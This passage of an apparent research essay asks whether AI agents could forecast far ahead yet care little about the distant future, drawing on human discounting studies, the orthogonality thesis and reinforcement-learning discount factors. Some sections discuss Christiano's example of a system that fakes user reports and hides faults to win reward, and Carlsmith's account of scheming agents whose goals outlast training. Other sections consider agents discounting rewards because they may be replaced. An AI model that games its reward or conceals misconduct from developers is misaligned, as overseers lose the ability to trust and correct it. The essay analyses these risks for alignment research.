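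The patients answered the questions about money normally, but with the photographs they kept choosing to wait even as the delay grew. The damage made them less sensitive to delay, the opposite of what we would expect if poor imagination caused impatience. Both studies were very small, and Patt and colleagues calculated that theirs could reliably detect only large differences.

Damage at the front of the brain does make people more impatient. In *Myopic discounting of future rewards after medial orbitofrontal damage in humans*, Sellitto and colleagues (2010) studied people with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. These patients chose smaller, immediate rewards more often than the comparison groups did, whether the reward was food, money or discount vouchers. Like the comparison groups, they were more willing to wait for money and vouchers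 than for food, so they weren't just taking whatever came first.

This part of the brain helps people judge what rewards are worth, so the change looks motivational. But damage to the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex also makes it harder to imagine future events. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, tried to separate the two effects in 12 patients and 41 healthy people. Participants made hypothetical choices involving small later payments (€80 or $100) and large ones (€1,500 or $2,000). Before some choices, they imagined a personal event that might happen around the time of the later payment.

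Healthy people discounted the large payments less steeply than the small ones, but the patients discounted both alike. Imagining an event made both groups more willing to wait. The patients could therefore use an imagined future when prompted, but they still did not respond normally to the size of the reward. Imagining may have helped them less than it helped healthy people, since their average gain was about a third smaller and the statistical evidence that the two groups benefited equally is weak.

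*Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* (Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with damage to the insula, a brain region involved in emotion and bodily feeling, responded less to sooner payments and so discounted later ones less. The damage probably made immediate rewards less tempting, since it is hard to believe that it improved their foresight.

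Other findings fit either explanation. *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* compared 22 patients with 17 healthy people and linked the patients' greater impatience to shrinkage in two brain regions. The researchers associate these regions with emotional importance and with imagining oneself in other situations, so the patients may have imagined the future less well, cared about it less, or both.

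An experiment with healthy people comes closer to separating judgment from choice. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (2010), Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made participants choose immediate rewards over larger, later ones more often. It didn't change their choices between two delayed rewards or their ratings of how attractive the immediate and delayed rewards were. If the pulses had impaired foresight, the ratings of delayed rewards should have fallen too.

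Figner and colleagues concluded that the region supports self-control. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* offers a different account based on brain scans, that the region changes how much people value a reward when they choose. Someone could then rate a delayed reward highly when nothing depends on the rating but value it less when choosing. That would still be a gap between what people judge and what moves them. But Kapetaniou and Soutschek argue in a 2025 review that activity in this part of the brain reflects several processes that contribute to patient choices, not only impulse control. So the experiment can't show by itself that the pulses disrupted self-control.

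Asking healthy people to imagine their future usually makes them more patient. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2021), in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). This means the average person who has imagined the future is more patient than about 67 per cent of those who haven't. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* puts the effect at 0.52, based on 47 studies. *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024), the latest meta-analysis, covers 12 studies of 951 adults with higher weight and reports effects of 0.55 on discounting and 0.31 on food choices.

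Episodic future thinking doesn't always reduce discounting. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports no significant effect on how people weighed future years of life. *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases* lists several trials that found no effect on discounting and others that found one.

Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts that imagining the future will make people more willing to wait, because people who see the future more clearly have less reason to adjust their estimates towards zero. Rösch and colleagues found that imagining worked better when it was vivid and when it concerned the delayed choice itself, which fits the model. However, some of the studies let participants imagine any future event they liked. A woman who pictures a friend's wedding next June learns nothing about what $100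 will be worth to her then, so if picturing the wedding makes her more willing to wait for the money, it probably doesn't do so by improving her forecast.

Rösch and colleagues also found that imagining pleasant events had a stronger effect. If imagination worked only by making forecasts more accurate, vividly picturing an unpleasant future should be just as useful for avoiding it. But pictures of diseased lungs had no detectable effect on smokers in the Philippines. Imagining the future seems to work partly by making it more appealing. That fits Böhm-Bawerk's suggestion that people may know about a future want but not be moved by it until the thought is vivid. If someone already had the facts right but acts on them only after picturing a wedding, picturing it added motivation to the foresight they already had.

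### If better forecasters are more patient

If noise explained all human impatience, the human case would be evidence against expecting capable AI agents to have short-term motivation. In the model, an agent that forecasts better has a lower α and so looks more patient. Suppose an agent with an α of 0.1 averages a hundred independent simulations of each outcome instead of relying on one. The variance of the noise falls by a factor of a hundred, so α falls to 0.001, and an outcome now has to be 1,000 periods away, instead of ten, before its weight drops to a half. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that more intelligent people may discount less because their forecasts are less noisy.

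If present bias were a failure of foresight, the capability horizon and the motivational horizon would lengthen together. An AI agent that behaved as if only the next week mattered would probably be unable to predict much beyond that week, and making it more capable would remove its apparent impatience. Human procrastination would be an example of limited foresight, so we would have no reason to expect it in an agent that could plan decades ahead.

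This reversal has limits. Averaging removes only errors that differ between simulations, so an agent with a mistaken picture of the world would repeat the mistake in every simulation. An agent that generally overestimates how good the future will be would also lose interest in some distant rewards as its forecasts improved.

Gabaix and Laibson assume that the agent gives the future full weight, and show why noisy forecasts may make it look impatient anyway. They don't show that good forecasters must care about the future. If developers trained an AI system to care only about the next week, it could get better at forecasting the following year without gaining any reason to act on those forecasts. So even if noise explained all human impatience, such an agent would still be possible, though people would no longer be an example of one.

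The evidence suggests that people have both present bias and noisy foresight. Such a person might give an outcome t years away a weight of β/(1 + αt), where β reflects present bias and α reflects the noise in their forecasts. With β = 0.85 and α = 0.1, an outcome ten years away gets a weight of 0.43. If better forecasts lowered α to 0.01, the weight would rise to 0.77, and with perfect forecasts it would be 0.85. In this example, poor foresight accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent neglect of the tenth year, although the true proportion could be quite different.

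An AI agent with only the impatience that humans would still have with perfect foresight might keep putting off steps in a long plan that take immediate effort. But it would have little reason to sacrifice the next decade for next month, since β discounts both by the same factor.

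## Does planning far ahead require caring about the far future?

Gabaix and Laibson describe someone who cares about the distant future but predicts it poorly. An AI planner with short motivation would be the reverse, predicting the distant future well but giving it little weight. The best-known argument that such an agent could exist comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) could be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

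Bostrom usually illustrates the orthogonality thesis with strange goals, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, but the thesis also covers time preference. Suppose a planning program forecasts perfectly and must choose between two projects. One yields 10 units of value next week, and the other yields 100 units in ten years. If the program gives the tenth year full weight, it picks the later project. If it gives that year a weight of 0.05, the later project is worth only 5 units, so it picks the earlier one. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the weight.

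Bostrom borrows a stranger case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about every day of his future except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. In the β–δ model, his β is 0 for future Tuesdays and 1 for all other days. Parfit considered such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his thesis requires only that the man could predict and plan as well as anyone.

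An extremely intelligent agent could care less about its future than its present. Someone might object that enough intelligence would lead it to believe that both matter equally, and that this belief would change what it does. Hume would have answered that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on this. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the agent could have stronger desires that override them, or it might never acquire those beliefs.

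Bostrom makes an exception for minds that can modify themselves, since an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Some time preferences would be unstable for a similar reason. If a sophisticated present-biased agent could rewrite its own motivation, it would remove the bias from all its later choices and become patient from tomorrow onwards. An agent that always cares about only the next thirty days has a reason to fix its cutoff permanently at day 30, because tomorrow it will start to care about day 31, which is worthless to it today. An agent that discounts steeply at a constant rate already agrees with its later selves, so it would leave its discounting alone. Some kinds of short-term motivation would therefore last even in agents that can rewrite themselves.

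### A dispute about what a search would find

In a footnote, Bostrom warns that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. That difference became important in a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written that the institute had failed to find a coherent design for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. One participant suggested giving the agent an extreme preference for the present. For example, an agent that wanted paperclips would always prefer one now to a hundred in a minute. The participant saw nothing unnatural about an agent that reasons well about consequences and is also this impatient.

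Another participant thought it very unnatural to separate foresight from motivation. Even an agent that cares only about the next minute will find it useful to think of a rock as a solid object that keeps its shape. But the rock will keep its shape for centuries, so the agent has a model that reaches far beyond the minute it cares about. If this happens throughout a mind with short-term goals, the participant argued, that mind will be very similar to one with long-term goals, and parts of it may start pursuing long-term goals of their own.

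Someone replied that the agent would know the rock was going to last but not care, and that this is conceivable because there are plenty of clever, short-sighted people. The objector conceded that an agent could think about the long term without caring about it, but said that nobody knows how to separate caring from thinking and modelling. The objector added that if we searched for programs that think about the long term, the first thousand we found would also care about it.

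Both sides now agree that an agent could plan far ahead without caring about the far future, but they disagree about how common such agents are. The example of present-biased people counters only the claim that such agents are impossible, which the objector had already given up. The orthogonality thesis, which the defender of impatient agents also invoked, has the same limitation because it is about which agents could exist, not which ones a search would find.

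The figure of a thousand programs was a guess, as nobody has run such a search. The rock example is also less persuasive than it looks. It shows that short-term motives can produce long-range knowledge, which makes it easier to see how an agent could have that knowledge without long-range motives. The objector still needs a reason why using a long-range model would create long-range wants.

### How long does an agent have to keep wanting something?

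Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gives one such reason in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He considers tasks such as large engineering projects, which AI systems then did badly. Plans for such tasks keep going wrong because the world is large and full of surprises. An agent that switched to a new target at every setback would never finish, so a successful agent must keep returning to the same one. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which concerns what the agent does rather than what it feels. He thinks being good at long tasks is almost the same thing as having wants of this kind.

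This is a good argument against the idea of an agent that carries out a ten-year project while caring only about the next month. Present bias also gets in the way of long tasks. Kleinberg and Oren's agent sometimes gives up halfway, which Soares would presumably count as a failure to keep wanting the goal.

But an agent can pursue a target persistently until a task ends without caring about anything that happens afterwards. Soares accepts that a chess program has wants in his sense, because it steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. It may do so for a hundred moves, and sacrifice its queen on the way, while assigning no value to anything after the last move. A builder with an eighteen-month contract may work around strikes, floods and a bankrupt supplier, and take no interest in the building once the final payment arrives. Soares's argument therefore implies that an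 agent's motivational horizon is roughly at least as long as the longest task it can complete by itself. Its capability horizon may be far longer, as with the builder, who can probably predict quite accurately when the roof will need replacing.

Even that minimum has exceptions. A mason who cares only about Saturday's wages can help build a cathedral that takes a century, provided someone else plans his work each week. A supervisor could likewise reward an AI agent every day for that day's progress on a ten-year project. Soares could fairly reply that the mason isn't completing a long task, and that the mason and his employers together form a system that keeps returning to one target. So someone in the arrangement has to keep wanting the cathedral, but it needn't be the mason.

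Soares also argues that an agent's wants may differ from the ones its developers trained it to have. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. Similarly, an agent trained on month-long tasks might come to want something that extends well beyond the month, and his argument gives no reason to assume that its concern would stop at the deadline.

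### Wants that outvote each other

In a critical review of Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that long tasks require persistent wanting but points out that an agent can want other things as well. An AI system might want to finish a long project and also want to be honest and helpful. If the want to be honest and helpful is stronger, it can override the want to finish whenever the two conflict, as stronger wants do in people. Soares's argument shows that a capable long-range agent has at least one durable want, but not that this want controls everything the agent does.

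Byrnes is thinking of integrity restraining ambition, but an immediate want could also outweigh a distant one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of an agent that likes both play and work. Each period of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per period. Each period of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, so work loses value more slowly with delay. The agent adds up the two kinds of value for each plan.

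| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plans to play once and then work. If it recalculates from scratch after playing, it faces the same table again and decides to play once more. It can repeat this forever, and so end up with the worst of the four plans. The repeated delay comes from combining a short-range want with a long-range one, not from present bias, since the agent discounts each activity at a constant rate.

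The agent can avoid this by remembering how long ago it made the plan. After one period, play should have 0.5 of its original weight and work 0.9. A second period of play then adds only 0.25, while postponing the work loses 0.27, so the agent starts work. Pitis proves a more general result from a few plausible assumptions. If objectives have different discount rates, a consistent agent can't always combine them into a reward that depends only on its current situation, so it may have to take the past into account.

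Most of the value in this agent's favourite plan comes from work, and most of that value lies several periods away. But an observer who watched the agent play period after period might conclude that it cares only about the near term. A person who never starts her novel might be similar. Even a year of not starting it would be poor evidence that she has no long-term wants.

### Short-term goals and long-term strategy

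In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) think that developers can get most of what they want from AI without building systems that have long-term goals. They compare two kinds of human work. Engineers, programmers and artists make things that other people can judge on their merits soon after they are finished. Leaders of companies and countries set strategies, which nobody can judge with confidence until they have been tried. Maximising next week's return on shares is a short-term goal in this sense, and maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one.

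Barak and Edelman call work short-term if someone can evaluate it soon, even if the worker has to look far ahead. They count designing a bridge as short-term, although the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test a design for stability before building it. The designer has to predict how traffic and weather will affect the steel over those decades, but may care only about whether the design passes next month's tests. So their "short-term" category includes agents that look far ahead but are motivated by near-term results. A chief executive who draws up a ten-year strategy mainly to secure this year's bonus might also fit that description.

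In the comments on the essay, Edelman discussed an agent whose reward depends on the predicted long-term results of its actions instead of the actual ones. He called it an interesting middle ground, but thought it closer to a long-term agent. That seems right about its planning, since it has to work out what would happen years from now. But it could still care only about a near-term reward. If a committee grades a thirty-year flood defence plan this afternoon, an agent that wants a good grade has to think about the next thirty years as the committee would, but its grade doesn't depend on whether the town later floods.

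Barak and Edelman also doubt that much skill at long-range strategy is possible. They expect forecasting ability to bring diminishing returns over longer horizons, because economies and societies are chaotic in roughly the way weather is. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, less than future doctors, who scored 1.2 above it. This is weak evidence, since companies also choose their leaders for experience, contacts and charm. If Barak and Edelman are right about chaos, though, an intelligent agent that cared about the next century could do little more for it than a less intelligent one could.

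Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI system will normally pursue the objective on which its developers trained it. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict one word at a time. To maximise its total score over a long text, it could have written "blah" again and again. The first few repetitions would score badly because they are very unlikely, but after about ten, another "blah" becomes almost certain and scores well. GPT-3 didn't do this. They take this as a sign that training on short-term objectives produces short-term goals. But GPT-3 may never have represented the possibility, in which case it lacked foresight as well as a long-term goal.

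Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied that short tasks can still select for long-term goals. In his comment *Mechanism 1*, he imagines a company that trains an AI system to write software. The company runs the code and rewards the system according to what users report in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that fakes the users' reports or hides evidence of faults. Weeks later, the company discovers some of the faking, labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the system on them. The system may learn not to fake anything, or it may learn to avoid only the faking that the company would later discover. In the second case, it has a goal that extends well beyond the first hour.

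Christiano adds that the same thing could happen without any retraining on those cases. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 have long-term goals and 950 misbehave whenever doing so benefits them in the short term. If the company catches and discards nine in ten of the short-term systems but none of the long-term ones, the long-term systems' share rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent. After a second round like the first, it reaches 84 per cent. The share rises because the short-term systems are easier to catch, even though no system has changed its goals.

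One objection in the same discussion was that companies would notice such tampering and take it seriously because it would cost them money. Christiano agreed that it would probably cost them something, but thought they would be tempted to train away the visible cases and move on. He put the chance that tampering would become a significant problem at 40 per cent if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time, but called this a wild guess.

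His argument is about which systems survive selection, so it doesn't count against the possibility of capable agents with short-term goals. In fact, he assumes that such agents are common at the start. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every kind of training, because the selection depends on short-term systems misbehaving and on developers finding out only later. But it does mean that developers can't use the length of the tasks they set an agent to infer how far into the future its goals extend.

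### What one example can establish

The experiments on work are good evidence against the claim that foresight always brings matching motivation. Present-biased people don't refute the weaker claim that any agent able to foresee the distant future must give it at least some weight. A better human counterexample might be an actuary who calculates what a pension fund will owe to strangers in sixty years. He may do this very well for this month's salary and forget about the fund the day he changes jobs. Many people make long-range forecasts for a living without caring much about what they forecast. Even so, the actuary has a mortgage, and perhaps children, and he spent years passing exams, so he is indifferent to one distant outcome rather than to the distant future as a whole.

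The same is true of the clever but short-sighted people in the LessWrong discussion. They train for careers, bring up families and save for houses, even if they put off their tax returns. Bostrom's argument and the chess program better support the possibility of an agent with no long-term wants. The chess program is a real case, but it can predict only the positions on a board.

How much evidence humans provide about how common it would be for AI agents to plan far ahead but care little about the far future depends on whether the causes of human impatience also operate in those agents. Suppose one theory holds that only 1 in 1,000 minds capable of long-range thought care little about the long range, and a rival theory holds that half of them do. The human case would favour the rival theory by 500 to 1 if humans were a random draw from all such minds and clearly cared little about the long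 range. Neither condition holds, because human motivation is mixed and developers don't pick AI systems at random from a collection that includes people. Humanity is also closer to a single draw than to eight billion, since human minds are so alike. Bostrom remarks that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains and were close neighbours in the space of possible minds.

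People are also a poor test of whether an agent could learn to think about the long term without first having long-term wants. Human foresight may have developed because people had winters to prepare for and children to raise. Language models are more informative. When someone in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay asked how an AI system trained only on short timescales could understand long-term planning, Christiano answered that language models learn by predicting the next word and still acquire a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods. But a system with that understanding may still be unable to carry out a long plan, which Soares argues requires something that keeps returning to the target until the work is done.

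## Do the causes of human present bias apply to AI agents?

If people are impatient because they get hungry and eventually die, we have little reason to expect the same impatience in a language model. But human impatience may instead come from experience with delayed rewards that often fail to arrive, and an AI system could learn to be impatient for the same reason during training.

### Rewards that disappear

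Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting by a bush for raspberries to ripen. Crows may strip the bush first. If crows come at a known, constant rate of λ a day, the berries survive for t days with probability e^(−λt), and the bird should multiply their value by that probability. This is exponential discounting with a daily discount factor of δ = e^(−λ).

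In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what happens if the rate is constant but unknown. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out his result. Suppose low rates are more likely than high ones, and each rate λ has a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that the average rate is k. The chance that the berries survive for t days is then the average of e^(−λt) over all possible rates:

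∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The result is the hyperbolic discount function.

A hyperbolic curve usually leads to changes of mind, but here it doesn't. In the earlier choice between 100 units on day 30 and 110 on day 31, with k = 0.2 a day, the options are worth 14.3 and 15.3 today, so the bird plans to wait for the 110. If no crows have come by day 30, they are probably rare, and the average estimate of the daily risk falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.029. The 110 is then worth 110/1.029, or about 107, which is more than the 100, so the bird still waits.

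Dasgupta and Maskin point out that present-biased people do the opposite of what Sozou's account predicts. In February, someone may plan to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, but when April comes she puts it off. On Sozou's account, she should be even less willing to put it off by then, because two months have passed without the task becoming unnecessary.

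Sozou's account also makes impatience a matter of belief. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that he assumes people value a delayed reward at its size times their estimate of the chance of getting it, so a dislike of waiting plays no part. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, report some support for this, since people's estimates of that chance fall hyperbolically with delay and those whose estimates fall faster discount more steeply. If risk were the whole explanation, impatient people would all be like the woman who doesn't save because she doubts that her pension fund will survive.

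### Rewards that arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation for present bias is that rewards sometimes arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10. The blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 20. Crows come at a rate of 0.1 a day, and each crop has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on each day before it is due.

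By their formula, the raspberries are worth 4.7 at the start and the blackberries 5.2, so the bird watches the blackberries. If five days pass with no ripe fruit and no crows, the raspberries are worth 6.5 and the blackberries 6.2, so the bird switches. Much of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen early, which has shrunk. Switching is the right response to this news, so the bird has no reason to prevent it.

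Dasgupta and Maskin assume that animals can judge how big a reward is and roughly when it will come, but not how likely it is to come early. Evolution therefore gave them urges that suit the average case, and these cause trouble when the timing is fixed. In experiments from the 1970s, pigeons chose between a little food soon and more food later, both at fixed times, and could change their choice partway through. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used this key at first. Most of those that later used it regularly had often switched from the larger reward to the smaller one in earlier rounds.

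These pigeons seem to have learned when the food would come, yet they still felt an urge that made sense only when the timing was uncertain. If human present bias works the same way, it is a case of foresight without matching motivation, because the urge doesn't depend on what the person now predicts. Dasgupta and Maskin find it puzzling that evolution didn't provide a way to turn such urges off. They suggest that turning them off may be physiologically difficult, or that learning to commit oneself works well enough.

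### Births, deaths and hunger

Evolution could also have made people impatient because having children late has disadvantages. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start from two of these: someone who delays having a child may die first, and the population keeps growing in the meantime. Evolution should therefore favour discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate.

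Mortality and population growth among our ancestors were too low to explain the impatience that researchers measure. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that annual mortality ranged from 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty, and that the population hardly grew over two million years. Measured discount rates are as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, calculated that the long-term interest rate should be about 2 per cent a year.

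Robson and Samuelson narrow the gap by adding disasters that strike everyone at once. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent a year for centuries, until a famine kills the same share of every age group and returns the population to its original size. Average growth is zero, but people who have children late still fall 2 per cent a year behind before the famine, and the famine doesn't help them catch up. If disasters affect some ages more than others, discount rates can also decline with age. But these rates depend on age, not on distance from the present, so people still keep to their plans. The theory could therefore explain steep discounting, but not present bias.

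Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996) attributes impulsive choices to hunger, pain, craving and similar states, which a nearby reward can trigger. A hungry person will take a small meal now over a larger one later, but Loewenstein expects them to choose between sums of money much as anyone else would.

Some behaviour fits this theory better than it fits a general discount function. In a study of childbirth, most of the women said beforehand that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, but most changed their minds after labour began. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that some would change their minds shortly before labour, but none did. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children found it harder to wait for a better prize when either prize was in front of them, but a photograph of the prizes helped them wait.

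Loewenstein writes that people often give in to such urges even though they fully know it is against their interest. His theory therefore directly describes foresight without matching motivation, but the mechanism it proposes depends heavily on having a body.

### The discount factor in training

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or person scores the result, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm may multiply each reward by a discount factor once for every step before it arrives. The factor works like δ, but applies per step instead of per day. As Fedus and colleagues explain, it can also represent the chance that the task will continue for another step, like the blackbird's chance of another day without crows. With a factor of 0.95, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 8 per cent of its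 value.

A discount factor like this would encourage steep discounting at a constant rate, which isn't present bias. It also applies per step, regardless of how long the step takes. If an agent sends an email in one step and waits a month for the reply in the next, both steps discount later rewards by the same factor.

Engineers can build an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues did so by having a system estimate the value of each action under many discount factors and combine the estimates, much as Sozou averages over rates of risk. Ordinary training with a single discount factor wouldn't produce hyperbolic discounting.

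Most developers of language models don't discount future rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1. A language model often gets a single reward at the end, such as for a correct answer, so discounting would penalise longer answers. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that discounting would weaken the most important signal, whether the finished answer is right.

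Discounting can make agents worse at long tasks. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained language models of three sizes to carry out requests across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and disabling the others. They compared a discount factor of 0.95 per turn with no discounting.

| Model size | Tasks completed, discount factor 0.95 | Tasks completed, no discounting |
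|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68% | 72% |
| 9 billion | 68% | 78% |
| 35 billion | 65% | 79% |

With discounting, an early step earned less credit the longer the attempt went on, even when the extra steps were necessary. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". The two smaller models learned to finish in 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns than models trained by a standard method, and the losses were concentrated in medium and hard tasks.

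*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that discounting hurt performance, this time in a text-based game. *Back to the Definition* (2026) found that a discount factor of 0.99 beat 0.8 by about 1 percentage point on one set of agent tasks and about 5 on another.

Some developers do discount future rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a discount at every turn and reports that choosing the right discount is crucial. Discounting can be useful when extra steps are wasteful. *GEM* (2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the answer was higher or lower. Lower discount factors pushed the model towards the best strategy, which is to halve the range with each guess.

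The discount factor describes how developers score behaviour during training, and the trained agent may not necessarily value the future in the same way. A model that learns to finish quickly may have picked up a habit of brevity without giving less weight to later results.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Without discounting, a reward at the end of an episode counts in full, and later rewards don't count at all. If an agent's motives matched this exactly, it would have a hard cutoff, which present-biased people don't have.

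An agent's motives may extend further into the future than its training requires. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines the episode as the period whose consequences training directly pressures a system to care about. If training lasts from January to July, the episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training. An agent trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. That goal might earn as much reward as wanting coins only within the ten minutes, so training might not remove it.

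Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, though some people care about those effects. But training penalises an agent that gives up reward within the episode for something later, unless the agent understands that it is in training and behaves accordingly.

Developers may also be wrong about how long the episode is. Carlsmith describes experiments by David Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, the agent should keep the 1 unit, and agents trained with simple versions of one common method did so. But with some settings, agents trained with a method called Q-learning gave the reward away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though that method was supposed to ignore rewards on later days.

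Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes makes an agent somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. An agent trained on month-long tasks would be used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it might come to care about them more easily. He admits that part of his view is a hazy intuition. Training on month-long tasks doesn't directly pressure an agent to care about the following century.

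In 2025 and 2026, researchers often used "long-horizon" for tasks much shorter than a month. Ma and colleagues use the term for tasks that take dozens of operations. Developers may use longer tasks for their most capable models, but long tasks are harder to train on, because a model learns nothing from a reward given only at the end if every attempt fails.

Ma and colleagues address this by checking after every turn how much of the task is done and rewarding any progress. In their alarm example, an agent that makes two of the three required changes scores 0.33, and one that makes all three scores 1.5. These frequent rewards needn't make the agent short-sighted, since finishing the task earns a much larger reward and each turn also gets credit for later progress.

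### Human text and the lack of a body

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by people, and this may be the most likely way for them to acquire present bias. Plenty of text describes people who break diets or put off their tax returns. A model that learned to predict what these people do might make similar choices when it acts, without any of the needs that made them impatient.

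However, a model can predict impatient people without being impatient, and it also learns to predict patient people, because text contains pension advice as well as accounts of broken diets. Writing may also understate impatience, because people usually write when they aren't starving or in pain, and Loewenstein proposes that people gradually forget how strongly an urge affected them. The next section covers tests of the models' own choices, which are better evidence than guesses about what text teaches them.

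AI agents also lack the bodily reasons for impatience. Story and colleagues argue that animals have a basic reason not to put off rewards for too long, because they may die first. A starving animal should discount even more steeply, since it is less likely to live to enjoy a later reward. AI agents don't starve or grow old, but their developers may shut them down or replace them.

An agent that faces a 5 per cent risk of replacement each month, and cares only about rewards it will still be there to collect, should give a reward a year away 0.54 times the weight of an immediate one. If it knew only that the risk averaged 5 per cent and Sozou's assumptions held, the figure would be about 0.63. In both cases the agent discounts because it expects that it may be replaced, so it would become patient if it learned that its developer planned to keep it for ten years. An agent that wanted a job done,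 no matter who did it, wouldn't need to discount for its own replacement.

Training might still produce something like Loewenstein's urges. If rewards usually came just after a program passed its tests, an agent might learn to respond strongly whenever a pass was within reach, and abandon a better plan to get one. This is speculative, but such behavior would resemble human present bias more closely than anything a constant discount factor could produce.

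### The commercial pull towards longer horizons

Companies have good reasons to want agents that work towards distant results. For example, Carlsmith expects people to want AI systems that maximize a company's profits over a year. Developers can't easily train for this directly, because every attempt would take a year. They could instead reward an agent straight away for actions that seem likely to raise next year's profits. The agent might then learn to care about those profits, or only about how its actions are assessed.

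Safety training may also teach concern for the distant future. If a user asks for help building a bomb, developers want a model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. They also don't want it to do a short task in a way that poisons drinking water a century later. Conversations that last only a few minutes could therefore teach a model to care about harm decades away. Or the model might learn only to refuse requests about bombs, which requires no concern for the future.

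Customers who want long-term results don't necessarily need agents with long-term goals. In Carlsmith's example, a system that cares only about immediate approval could help someone make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, provided that this person can recognise good advice. Carlsmith thinks systems with short-term goals could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, and he suggests training on shorter tasks to reduce risk. But he thinks developers may well train systems with long-term goals anyway.

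Customers also want speed. Story and colleagues describe a lawyer paid by the hour who might sensibly buy a quick sandwich on a working day but queue for a better lunch at the weekend. A company that pays for every minute an agent runs has a similar reason to want it to finish quickly. This could lead developers to reward shorter attempts, though Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this can hurt performance on hard tasks.

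Commercial pressure should lengthen capability horizons, and it will probably lengthen motivational horizons at least enough for agents to finish the tasks that companies sell. It gives developers less reason to make agents care about what happens after those tasks are done. It should also work against present bias, because few customers would pay for an agent that keeps putting off tedious steps.

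### Which causes carry over

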